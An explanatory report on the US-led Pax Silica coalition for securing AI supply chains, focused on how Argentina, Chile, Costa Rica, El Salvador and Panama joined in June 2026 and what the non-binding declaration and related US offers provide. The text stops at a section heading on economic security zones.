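# Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama in the US-led Pax Silica initiative

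## What Pax Silica is and how it grew

Pax Silica is a coalition of governments that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence. Its members cooperate on minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and data centres, and on the transport that connects them. The coalition had seven members at its launch and 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama became its first Latin American members in June 2026.

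The name combines the Latin *pax* ("peace") with silica, the compound in sand from which manufacturers make silicon for chips. It echoes Pax Romana and Pax Americana, both terms for peace under a dominant power.

A government joins by signing the Pax Silica Declaration, a short statement of shared aims. The European Union has also signed. The declaration is not legally binding, according to the *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information issued two days after Singapore signed.

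### One AI server, traced back to the mine

An AI server is a cabinet of specialised processors in a data centre, which supplies cooling, network connections and a large, uninterrupted flow of electricity. No single country controls this stage, but cheap energy and the money to build on a large scale are unevenly spread. The Gulf states have both, which gives them a place in the supply chain despite their small part in chipmaking.

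The server came to the data centre by sea or air, and its parts had crossed several borders before that. The weak points in shipping are narrow sea passages more than dominant firms. After Iranian officials warned that vessels in the Strait of Hormuz could become targets, David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology think tank, predicted effects further down the AI supply chain. He said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Geopolitical Tensions Highlight Need for Resilient AI Supply Chains* that the first signs would come in shipping and in the energy that chip factories and computing need. Customs officers also worry about provenance, the documented origin of a good and the record of who has held it since. Without it, they cannot easily tell a legitimate processor from a smuggled or counterfeit one.

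Before going into the server, the processors passed through assembly and test, the last stages of chipmaking, in which machines cut the finished silicon, package it and check it. Factories in East and Southeast Asia do most of this work.

The previous step in the supply chain, chip manufacturing, depends on a handful of companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. TSMC depends on a Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms produce about half of the silicon wafers on which chipmakers print circuits.

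The factories need very pure metals and chemicals. China dominates refining, which turns ore, concentrate or brine into material pure enough for industry. The Australian Institute of International Affairs calls China's hold on refining capacity a near-monopoly and says Beijing has already used it to pressure Japan and the United States.

The supply chain starts with mining. Governments call minerals "critical" when they consider them economically essential and at risk of supply disruption. The best-known are the rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and electronics. China mined 69.2% of the world's rare earths in 2024, excluding undocumented extraction, according to the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs. Mining of other minerals is spread across more countries, but a country with large deposits of a metal can still send its ore abroad for refining.

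The United States is strong in chip design, software and data centres, but it depends on Taiwan for the most advanced chips, on the Netherlands for the machines that make them and on China for much of the refined material. A stoppage at any one of these points could hold up the finished server. When Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau opened the coalition's second summit in June 2026, he likewise argued that no single country controls every part of the chain and that trusted partners are stronger together than any centrally planned economy (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026).

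### Why the State Department built a coalition

The US government had been working on parts of this problem for years. *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, from the Atlantic Council think tank, divides the earlier policies into two tracks, "protect" and "promote". The protect track consisted mainly of restrictions. In October 2022 the Biden administration limited exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, in coordination with the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2025 it added the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI computing power. Under the promote track, the government tried to build up friendly suppliers and networks abroad, usually with a separate programme for each link of the supply chain.

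India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) objected to being placed in the second tier, which kept them at least a generation behind the best technology. The second Trump administration withdrew the framework. All three countries have since signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which has no tiers.

Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, has run the initiative from the start. He had already set out the thinking behind it in his 2021 book, *The Wires of War*. According to Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, the book divides technological rivalry into a "front end", the contest over information and narratives online, and a "back end" of computing power, tools and supply chains. Helberg considered the back-end contest with China the one that would shape the future geopolitical order.

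The Senate confirmed Helberg in October 2025, and the first Pax Silica summit followed about two months later. Helberg publicly justified a new body by saying that "there is no grouping specifically built to manage the AI economy," the Italian outlet Startmag reported. He also thinks the "digital sovereignty" promoted in some United Nations texts risks "synchronized mediocrity", and prefers what he calls "innovation sovereignty".

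Observers disagree about how far the coalition is directed at China. The Declaration does not name China, but the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs reads the initiative as a response to China's growing dominance. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration's Pax Silica agreement* (2026) describes it as part of a strategy of pushing allies to stop working with rivals such as China. The Atlantic Council sees a broader attempt to build an economic order, not only to deny things to Beijing, but also notes that people inside the Trump administration disagree about China. That disagreement showed in the week of the launch, when Washington announced that it would let the chip designer Nvidia sell its advanced H200 processors to Chinese buyers. Bean, who manages technology policy at the research group ORF America, found the decision hard to reconcile with the stakes that officials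 described at the summit.

The supply-chain evidence favours the Hungarian institute's reading, at least for minerals. Mining and refining are most concentrated in China, so any serious effort to spread them out will reduce dependence on it, even if the text does not name China.

### The launch and the first fourteen signatories

Helberg chaired the first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"* (2025) records that the meeting opened with a signing ceremony and lists seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

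Two other accounts of the day, NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, also include the Netherlands and the UAE among the founding countries. Both countries attended, but neither signed that day. The UAE signed a month later and the Netherlands in June 2026.

Fortune (2025) described the founders as Washington's most trusted partners in AI and noted that Singapore was the only one from Southeast Asia, although Malaysia was also investing in semiconductors and data centres. Bean found the selection "a bit haphazard", with India missing and Canada, Taiwan and the EU present only as guests. Officials and experts told Bean privately that preparations were extremely rushed. The summit produced no private-sector projects or specific incentives.

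Seven more governments signed over the next five months:

- **12 January 2026:** Qatar. The date comes from Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Qatar and the United States Sign the "Pax Silica" Declaration* (2026).
- **Mid-January 2026:** the UAE, a few days after Qatar, according to The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026).
- **20 February 2026:** India, on the sidelines of an AI summit in New Delhi, with Helberg present, as reported in ThePrint's *India joins US-led Pax Silica declaration at AI Impact Summit* (2026).
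- **17 March 2026:** Sweden. The foreign minister signed during a visit to Houston, according to Sweden's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Sweden joins Pax Silica initiative* (2026).
- **16 April 2026:** the Philippines, whose inclusion Helberg announced that day.
- **Between early February and early May 2026:** Finland, which is missing from a press list of 3 February and present in a Norwegian government list of 6 May.
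- **6 May 2026:** Norway, whose ambassador signed in Washington.

That makes fourteen, the figure given in *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), from Norway's Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries. The American announcement, published in The Gilmer Mirror as *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026), calls Norway the fifteenth. Greece may account for the difference. Some press lists counted it as a signatory from February, but its ambassador signed only in June, according to the Greek newspaper Naftemporiki. This explanation is uncertain because the American announcement's list of earlier members omits Greece.

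The newcomers filled particular gaps. According to the Atlantic Council, Qatar and the UAE bring energy and sovereign capital, India has engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals, and Sweden makes equipment for 5G mobile networks. The Australian Institute of International Affairs expects Washington to look to the Philippines for minerals that now come from China. The United States gave Norway a leading role in diversifying mineral supply. Norway's trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, however, talked mostly about market access and how closer ties to advanced technology industries might benefit Norwegian companies. A government could evidently sign for commercial reasons without sharing all of Washington's strategic ones.

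Early entry still matters. On 15 November 2026 Helberg convened a "Founders Retreat", where ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the ten as the original seven plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which leaves out all five Latin American members.

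### Signing, attending and endorsing

Governments can take part in Pax Silica without signing. Taiwan, home to TSMC, is the most important one to do so, and a coalition for the AI supply chain would make little sense without it. The list of participants that the State Department published on 11 December 2025, the day before the launch, did not include Taiwan. A fact sheet on the initiative's web page listed "guest contributions" from Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In response to suggestions of a snub, Helberg said that "Taiwan was at the table" and had joined the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors, according to Focus Taiwan, the English-language site of Taiwan's Central News Agency.

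Taiwan went from attending to endorsing on 27 January 2026, when it signed a joint statement with the United States at an economic dialogue in Virginia. The two agreed to "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration" and to work closely with its signatories. Lin (2026), in *Lai*, noted that the statement left open whether Taiwan would sign the Declaration itself. Asked about this in December, Helberg had said it depended on "a mutual coming of the minds on the text". Taiwan sent its deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou, to the June summit, still as a non-signatory participant.

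Taiwan supports the principles, sends officials to the meetings and has its own working arrangement with Washington, but has not signed the Declaration. Because the Declaration is non-binding, the difference between this and full membership is more political than legal, and small enough that even careful writers can blur it. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written after the June summit, describes the grouping as 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan".

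Estonia has yet another status. It became an "observer state" on 25 June 2026 and signed a separate text on artificial intelligence, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Around that summit, 35 countries signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which concerns a pro-growth approach to AI regulation. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Press reports that a country has "joined" can therefore refer to different acts.

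### How it differs from the Minerals Security Partnership

The closest predecessor is the Minerals Security Partnership, which the Biden administration launched in 2022 and which Bean describes as 14 countries plus the EU. Its members worked on the early stages of the supply chain, looking for ways to finance mines and processing plants outside China. Pax Silica combines those stages with chip factories, data centres, networks and energy in one framework. The Atlantic Council counts this among the coalition's new features. Under the old arrangement, a country could be a preferred partner for minerals and a second-class one for chips, which caused diplomatic friction.

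The Atlantic Council finds that Washington has also chosen Pax Silica's members more transactionally and for specific capabilities, with at least three committing money through their sovereign wealth funds. The old partnership was still holding meetings and adding partners in December 2025, NE Global reported, so the new coalition did not simply replace it. Bean wanted the two joined, and wanted Washington to offer partners a firm commitment in return for their cooperation. One suggestion was a 20-year offtake agreement, a contract to buy a plant's future output, under which the US Defense Department would buy minerals such as gallium from a new facility in Canada or Australia. A guaranteed buyer makes it easier to raise money to build a plant.

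The narrower partnership had an advantage on minerals because it dealt with nothing else. In 2026, before the June summit, the Atlantic Council judged that Pax Silica's members still depended on outsiders for raw materials and that Australia and India could not meet the need alone. It proposed a fund to build refineries in the producing countries and warned against signing memorandums with those countries while continuing to process their ore elsewhere. At that point, Chile, the world's largest copper producer, and Argentina, which has some of the world's largest lithium deposits, were still outside the coalition.

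## How the five countries joined in June 2026

Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica around its second summit, which the State Department held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. They were half of that week's ten new signatories. American officials named four of the five on the first day, and El Salvador appeared on the official list on the second.

### The run-up to the summit

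The United States had been courting some of these governments since March. José Antonio Kast became president of Chile on 11 March, and the next day Chile and the United States signed a joint declaration on critical minerals and rare earths. The declaration set up regular consultations between them three months before Chile joined the coalition. The law firm DLA Piper's *US and Chile sign joint declaration on critical minerals* (2026) links the declaration to the search for reliable supply chains and to Kast's plans to attract foreign investment to the sector.

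Helberg toured Guyana, Panama and Costa Rica from 12 to 16 May. In Panama he met the ministers of foreign affairs, finance and commerce, according to Newsroom Panama's *Jacob Helberg the U.S. Under Secretary for Economic Affairs Holds Meetings*. The State Department listed energy security and critical minerals among the trip's main purposes, but in Costa Rica Helberg also visited Intel's facilities in Heredia province, where he met executives and saw the manufacturing operations, A.M. Costa Rica reported. Panama and Costa Rica signed six weeks later, but Guyana did not.

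The Organization of American States held its General Assembly in Panama City from 22 to 25 June. Landau, the deputy secretary of state, met President José Raúl Mulino there that week, according to AS/COA, a New York organisation that follows Latin American politics. Landau was back in Washington by the 25th to address the summit.

The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed first, joining on Tuesday 23 June, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026) reports that European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a senior official had travelled to the United States that Tuesday to sign and would stay for the summit on Thursday.

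### 25 June: nine names

The summit opened at the US Institute of Peace. Technology companies, investors, business executives and officials from at least two dozen countries attended, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) reports that 35 countries and regions took part over the two days, well above the number of signatories.

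Helberg opened the meeting by calling Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He then announced that the United States would spend $50 million on a system to speed trusted AI-related cargo through Panama, set up an economic security zone with Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and develop a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University. He also presented the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, the separate text on AI regulation. Panama was the only one of the five Latin American countries with a part in the new projects that Jewish Insider and IANS reported.

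Helberg told the audience that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had officially joined. He said Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would sign that week, bringing the total to 22.

Later that day, Landau dropped the distinction and announced all nine as new signatories. He added that economies from the Western Hemisphere were joining for the first time, presumably not counting the United States. Neither official named El Salvador.

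### 26 June: the Latin American signatures

The signing ceremony for the Latin American governments followed on the morning of 26 June. Argentina's ambassador in Washington, Alec Oxenford, attended when his country joined (Idiart, 2026, *EE.UU. destacó la alianza estratégica con la Argentina*).

Panama had joined by 26 June 2026, although some accounts give the date as 29 June. Panamá América's *Panamá oficializa su adhesión a Pax Silica para impulsar la innovación* (2026) described the accession as official on 26 June, and two other Panamanian newspapers reported it the same day. The later date may come from several reports on the summit that appeared on Monday 29 June, the first working day after it.

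El Salvador's entry is harder to date. The Salvadoran outlet Dinero reports that the country's ambassador to the United States, Milena Mayorga, announced it and that Landau spoke at the ceremony, but does not give the date. Landau's list on 25 June did not include El Salvador. At 1:52 p.m. Washington time on 26 June, the regulatory news service MLex reported in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) that the State Department had revealed ten new signatories. El Salvador was the tenth. About twenty minutes later, *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China* (Silva, 2026) still named only four Latin American newcomers.

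El Salvador must therefore have signed between Landau's speech and the early afternoon of the next day, most likely at the morning ceremony. Two sources point to the evening of the 25th instead. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*, an entry in a database of technology policy, dates all ten signatures to 25 June. But the Europeans had signed two days earlier, so the entry probably just uses the summit's opening date. A photo caption in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), last updated on the 25th, already gives a total of 24 members, which fits only if El Salvador is included, though someone may have known that evening that a tenth government would sign.

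### What the governments wanted and what Washington praised

Panama's newspapers presented membership as a way to attract investment. Panamá América described Panama as establishing itself as a destination for foreign capital, with specialised jobs in high-value industries to follow. Crítica's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar el desarrollo tecnológico* (2026) listed sectors that could benefit, including semiconductors, artificial intelligence and digital infrastructure. La Estrella de Panamá's *Panamá se incorpora a Pax Silica para potenciar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) also stressed semiconductors and AI. At the summit, Helberg said his interest in Panama was in the goods that pass through it. The two aims are compatible, but moving other countries' chips through Panama faster would not by itself create a chip industry there.

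The two sides were closer on the economics in Argentina's case. The country joined as a supplier of critical minerals and energy, two important links in the AI supply chain, according to Inversor Latam's *Argentina se suma a Pax Silica* (2026). Helberg also praised a "great convergence of values" between the Trump administration and President Javier Milei's, Idiart reported.

The explanatory text of a proposal in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies argues that joining Pax Silica helps create the conditions for greater "technological sovereignty" as value chains and technology trade change. An Argentine legislator could evidently support the coalition in the hope of more national control over technology, even though Helberg distrusts talk of "digital sovereignty".

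El Salvador based its case on what its government had already done with technology. Mayorga said membership recognised the country's progress in putting public services online and adopting new tools. She described El Salvador as a regional leader in fields including health, education, data centres, nuclear energy and financial security connected with Bitcoin, and said it wanted more investment and technical talent in them. In reply, Landau called the country a reliable partner with a robust technological ecosystem. Unlike Argentina, El Salvador did not offer a raw material or a particular industrial product.

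The earlier contacts with Washington are the best guide to what was at stake for Chile and Costa Rica. Chile's contacts concerned foreign capital for minerals, and in Costa Rica Helberg talked in May about security cooperation, trade and American investment. Investment is common to all five cases.

### Reconciling the membership counts

The published totals for June range from 22 to 24, mainly because counts differ on whether to include El Salvador and the EU, which is a signatory but not a country.

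| Date in 2026 | New signatories | Countries | Countries plus the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 6 May | None (starting total) | 14 | 14 |
| 23 June | EU, Germany, Greece, Netherlands | 17 | 18 |
| 25–26 June | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama | 22 | 23 |
| 26 June (probable date) | El Salvador | 23 | 24 |
| 31 July | Italy | 24 | 25 |
| 23 October | Paraguay | 25 | 26 |

Helberg's figure of 22 matches the number of countries in the initiative before El Salvador joined, not counting the EU. Adding the EU gives 23, the figure in the Argentine congressional text, which counts "countries and entities". Adding El Salvador gives 24, the State Department's figure.

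Some press counts are inconsistent. The National's article lists 21 members, including Argentina and Costa Rica but not Chile or Panama, although its caption gives 24. Benzinga's *US, Allies Move To Strengthen AI Supply Chains* (2026) names four new signatories "among seven others", which would make eleven if the seven are additional, whereas the department listed ten.

Italy joined on 31 July, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Italy joins the Pax Silica* (2026). Helberg had hinted at the summit that it would join soon. Its accession explains why ITIF counted a total of 25 in August and why Bean counts 24 countries besides the EU.

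### The Shield of the Americas

All five governments also belong to the Shield of the Americas, the US-led security coalition that President Trump launched in March 2026. On 5 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an agreement with military officials from 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries to fight drug-trafficking groups. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, describes the participants as ideologically aligned with the Trump administration and names all five countries among them. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, which all had left-wing presidents at the time, were not part of the agreement.

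Two days later Trump received friendly leaders from the region in Florida. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM 2026) lists the presidents or presidents-elect of all five countries among the guests. It says the guests were chosen for their ideological affinity with Trump, support for US policy or close cooperation with the United States. PISM found no sign of a joint final document. Trump publicly signed only a proclamation of the United States' own commitment to fighting the cartels. Like Pax Silica, the Shield places few legal obligations on its members, so taking part mainly shows a government's political alignment.

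Governments can also take the same stand for different reasons. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, sees real ideological bonds between Trump and Milei, including shared scepticism about the role of government. It thinks Panama's Mulino probably attended because refusing might have brought tariffs or worse. Similar caution could have influenced Panama's decision on Pax Silica three months later, though the promise of investment would be reason enough to sign a non-binding text.

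### Political alignment or economic value?

Every Latin American country that signed in June was also in the Shield, while the region's two largest economies, Brazil and Mexico, were in neither coalition. Their absence is odd on economic grounds alone, because Brazil has some of the world's largest rare-earth reserves and Mexico assembles many of the servers that American data centres use. Bean reports that others have criticised the initiative for excluding Mexico and Canada. "Excluding" may be too strong a word, however, because a left-wing government may have had its own reasons to stay away from a project so closely tied to the Trump administration.

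The timing of Chile's signing fits a political explanation but does not prove it. Chile signed under Kast, a conservative, after four years under the left-wing Gabriel Boric. It had the same copper under both presidents, so the change of government could explain why it joined. But Pax Silica was only three months old when Boric left office, and seven of its first fourteen members joined after the launch, so Chile might also have joined after the launch under any president.

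Colombia is more informative because a friendlier government there brought a minerals deal but not quick membership of Pax Silica. AS/COA counted Colombia among Trump's gains in the region after the June election, and the new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, has since taken office. Secretary of State Marco Rubio went to Barranquilla to sign a critical-minerals framework and a civil nuclear agreement with Colombia (Fox News, *Secretary Rubio speaks as US signs nuclear, mineral pacts in South America*). ITIF counted 25 members of Pax Silica in August and Paraguay became the 26th in October, so Colombia did not sign in between.

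RANE names twelve of the countries in the March military agreement. Six of them, Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Peru, had not joined Pax Silica by late October. Neither security cooperation nor mineral wealth guaranteed membership. AS/COA reported that Rubio called Ecuador "the most involved and aggressive partner" in the campaign against the cartels. Peru is one of the world's leading copper producers, and Bolivia has enormous deposits of lithium.

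Outside Latin America, Washington has been less concerned with governments' politics. The United Kingdom and Australia were founding members under centre-left governments, and Norway joined under one in May. All three are long-standing military allies, which may have mattered more than their domestic politics. In Latin America, good relations with the Trump administration seem close to a requirement, and what a country can supply helps explain which friendly governments joined first. Argentina and Chile have minerals, Costa Rica has Intel, and Panama has its ports and canal. El Salvador has the weakest claim to a place in the physical supply chain, and its closeness to Washington probably counted for more.

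### Paraguay follows in October

Paraguay was the only Latin American country to join between the summit and late October. It signed on 23 October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026). Foreign Minister Rubén Ramírez Lezcano signed at a State Department ceremony with Helberg, according to Telecompaper's *Paraguay joins US scheme to boost AI supply chain*. Paraguay was also part of the March military agreement, so it fits the political pattern of the first five.

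Helberg's welcome to Paraguay emphasised its hydropower and critical minerals, according to *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para "superinteligencia"* (Riveros, 2026). President Santiago Peña wants a more ambitious role, in which the country produces technology instead of only consuming it and uses its clean energy to attract investment and create jobs, according to the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación's *Paraguay busca ganar protagonismo tecnológico tras su ingreso a Pax Silica* (2026).

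## What a signature commits a country to and what it makes available

A government that signs the Pax Silica Declaration endorses a set of shared aims but acquires no legal duties or rights. It becomes a partner with which the United States may negotiate more specific agreements. Any money, training or technology would come through separate deals and US programmes.

### The text of the Declaration

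The Declaration has twelve short paragraphs. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), and a later copy, the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, has the same wording. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama therefore presumably signed the same text as the founders, with no special terms.

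In the opening paragraphs, the signatories say they want prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and agree that these depend on a reliable supply chain. They expect AI to create demand for energy, critical minerals, manufacturing and infrastructure as well as software. This broad view explains how Chile, a copper exporter, and Panama, with its canal, can belong to an AI coalition.

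On supply chains, the signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on what they call strategic stacks, meaning layers of technology that depend on one another. They list software, advanced AI models, networks, computing and chips, manufacturing, transport, energy, and "minerals refining and processing". The list is open-ended but doesn't mention mining. Argentina and Chile could cite the reference to refining and processing in support of processing more of their minerals at home, but no signatory promises to pay for a refinery. The signatories look mainly to private companies for money and ideas.

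The paragraph on dependence comes closest to an exchange. The signatories say that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers committed to fair market practices. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This commits them only to trying, and the offer is to trusted partners rather than to signatories as such. They don't define an excessive dependency or a trusted partner.

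The signatories want to coordinate against overcapacity (factories able to produce far more than buyers want) and dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices). American and European officials often make both complaints about China. On sensitive technology, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" against undue access, influence or control. Each government thus enforces its own rules, so Panama, for example, does not have to copy American export controls.

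The signatories also intend to improve "investment security", which usually means screening foreign purchases of sensitive companies and infrastructure. The Declaration does not include a model screening law or a list of unwelcome investors. It also does not prohibit signatories from belonging to Chinese-led bodies, so any pressure to avoid them comes from outside the text. The signatories also say they seek to build trusted information networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres.

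### Legal status

In the text, governments affirm, recognise, believe, encourage, seek and intend, but the usual treaty word "shall" does not appear. The text sets no deadlines or targets and has no budget, secretariat, voting rules, dispute settlement process, ratification clause or procedure for leaving. A government could presumably leave by announcing it or by no longer attending meetings, though this might hurt its standing in Washington.

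All this fits Singapore's description of the text as non-binding. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's signature as "committing to working with global partners" on AI and supply-chain security, which is a promise to cooperate but not to take any particular measure.

None of the five Latin American governments appears to have needed a legislative vote. Their constitutions require legislative approval for treaties, but a statement without legal obligations is not normally a treaty. The timing also suggests that no vote was needed, because the State Department published its list of new signatories on 26 June, the day of the Latin American ceremony, without waiting for ratification. A later, binding agreement with the United States could still need a vote.

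The ease of joining has drawn criticism in Britain. In a 2026 opinion article for Labour Outlook, Steve Howell could find no sign that Parliament had debated the Declaration before the government signed it. A future president of any of the five countries could probably abandon the policy just as easily, without asking the legislature, so investors planning a mine or factory that will operate for decades cannot rely much on the signature alone.

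### One common text, many separate deals

The more specific commitments are in agreements between Washington and individual partners, an approach Bean calls a "hub-and-spoke model". Japan's arrangement is an early example. In their statement of 11 December 2025, Tokyo and Washington presented Pax Silica as building on memorandums they had signed on critical minerals, shipbuilding, and science and technology. The National reports that the UAE has an "AI Acceleration Partnership" with the United States.

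A country can sign a separate agreement with the United States before it signs the common text. Chile signed its minerals declaration with Washington three months before joining the coalition, and Argentina also has its own minerals agreement with Washington. Some arrangements involve more than two governments. Jewish Insider reported that the United States, Israel and the UAE held their first three-way economic dialogue during the June summit.

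Under this structure, two governments can sign the same text and get very different results. Kazakhstan joined in the same week as the Latin American countries and was promised a joint economic zone. Panama received a role in the $50 million cargo-verification project. The other four Latin American countries had to hope that their signatures would help in later talks. El Salvador has less to bargain with in those talks than a country with a scarce mineral or a busy port.

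### What Washington has offered

By December 2026, US officials had linked five main offers to Pax Silica or its wider aims. Signing does not automatically give a country a share in any of them.

| Offer | Sum | Source of the money | Who can benefit | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Fund | $250 million | US foreign assistance, with Congress's cooperation | Minerals, infrastructure and manufacturing projects | Still a proposal in September; no known award to the five |
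| Investment pool | $1 trillion or $4 trillion in reported assets; amount for projects unknown | SoftBank, Temasek, Mubadala and others, plus $250 million from the US | Projects that the investors choose | No known investment in the five |
| "Concierge" service | No known budget | Buyers pay for what they order | Buyers of American AI products | No known purchase by the five |
| Foundry School | No known budget | Not public | US participants first; foreign places depend on talks with Congress | US sessions scheduled from September; Stanford stage due in January 2027 |
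| Economic security zones | No known total | Mainly private investment, if companies commit | Countries that negotiate a zone | Plans in Kazakhstan and the Philippines; none known in the five |

#### The Pax Fund and the investment pool

The $250 million figure comes from two announcements in the same week. On Monday 23 March 2026 Helberg said the United States would contribute that sum to an investment consortium, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). On Thursday the State Department announced a Pax Silica Fund of the same size and said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the money, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. The two announcements probably concern the same money, so adding the figures would count the American contribution twice. Bean also treats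 the fund and the consortium as one effort.

The department said the fund was for infrastructure, manufacturing, and the mining and processing of critical minerals. All five countries could propose projects in at least one of these areas, but the fund is small for its purpose. Divided equally among the 25 signatories other than the United States, it would provide $10 million each, while one large copper mine can cost several billion dollars.

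At an event recorded in CFR's *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, Helberg described the fund as a way to "leverage public dollars", which means using a small public contribution to attract much more private money. A grant for a feasibility study or a guarantee against some of the losses can make a bank willing to finance a project. By that standard, the fund's success depends more on whether other investors follow than on its size.

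The investment pool is supposed to supply those investors. Its first participants include the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, Singapore's state-owned Temasek and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. The United States would administer the pool, according to Transport Topics' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund*. The pool focuses on energy, critical minerals and semiconductors.

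Reports of the global investment fund's size differ by a factor of four. Bloomberg Government gives as much as $1 trillion in assets under management, while Techstrong.it's *Trump Administration Eyes $4 Trillion Global Investment Fund to Shield Supply Chains* gives $4 trillion in funding. "Funding" is misleading because assets under management are everything an investor looks after, including shares, property and companies it already owns. Participation is also voluntary, so a sovereign fund could join with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets and put none of it into a Latin American mine.

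Six months after the announcements, the public part had not yet been put into practice. In early September, Jamison (2026) called the $250 million fund "proposed" in *Foundry School to Address Skilled Worker Gap in US Manufacturing*. The Panama pilot was further along. Its funding notice, the State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), set an application deadline of 20 August. Bean wanted the investment pool to produce "a few early wins" but found that nobody had yet announced clear public-private partnerships.

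#### Help with buying American AI

In February 2026 the United States also offered a "concierge" service for buying American AI products. It can help a ministry find a supplier and deal with American officials, but it does not by itself lower the price or provide an export licence.

The Trump administration created a separate scheme, the American AI Exports Program, to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. Groups of companies in the programme can receive financing support, preferential export licensing and US government help in winning foreign contracts, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin think tank. GPPi describes the programme as running alongside Pax Silica and says its exact form was still unknown in August.

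The advantages therefore go first to the companies selling the technology. A Costa Rican or Salvadoran agency might benefit from cheaper credit or a faster licence, but only as a customer of one of these groups. Membership of Pax Silica might make American officials keener to promote a sale there, though the text does not require it.

#### The Foundry School

The Foundry School is a training programme in advanced manufacturing, and the only one of the five offers with a published timetable of activities. Helberg announced it in June as a project for the whole coalition. The State Department would sign a memorandum with Stanford University to develop a curriculum that institutions across the member economies could adopt.

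The version that Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched on 3 September was much more American. Jamison describes a 17-session course, with regional sessions at seven US universities from September and ten sessions at Stanford from January 2027. Those seven universities and Stanford match the count of eight campuses in *ASU partners with new national Foundry School* (2026), from Arizona State University's student newspaper, The State Press. Participants first study factory design, supply chains and the basics of running a plant. At Stanford they move on to automation, precision tooling and defence manufacturing, and the last session covers mistakes in earlier manufacturing ventures.

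Founders and chief executives of manufacturing companies teach every session. They come from the United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and India; Latin America is not mentioned. The case made for the school in September was also based on US labor needs. Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute estimate that US manufacturers may need as many as 3.8 million workers by 2033.

The curriculum is meant for foreign trainees too, but in September the State Department was still working with Congress on bringing in people from Pax Silica countries. Costa Rica, where Intel operates, has an obvious use for such training. A curriculum that its own universities could teach would reach many more people than a few places at Stanford. Bean, who counts the school among the coalition's few notable results, would like it extended to meet demand in developing countries.

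#### Economic security zones

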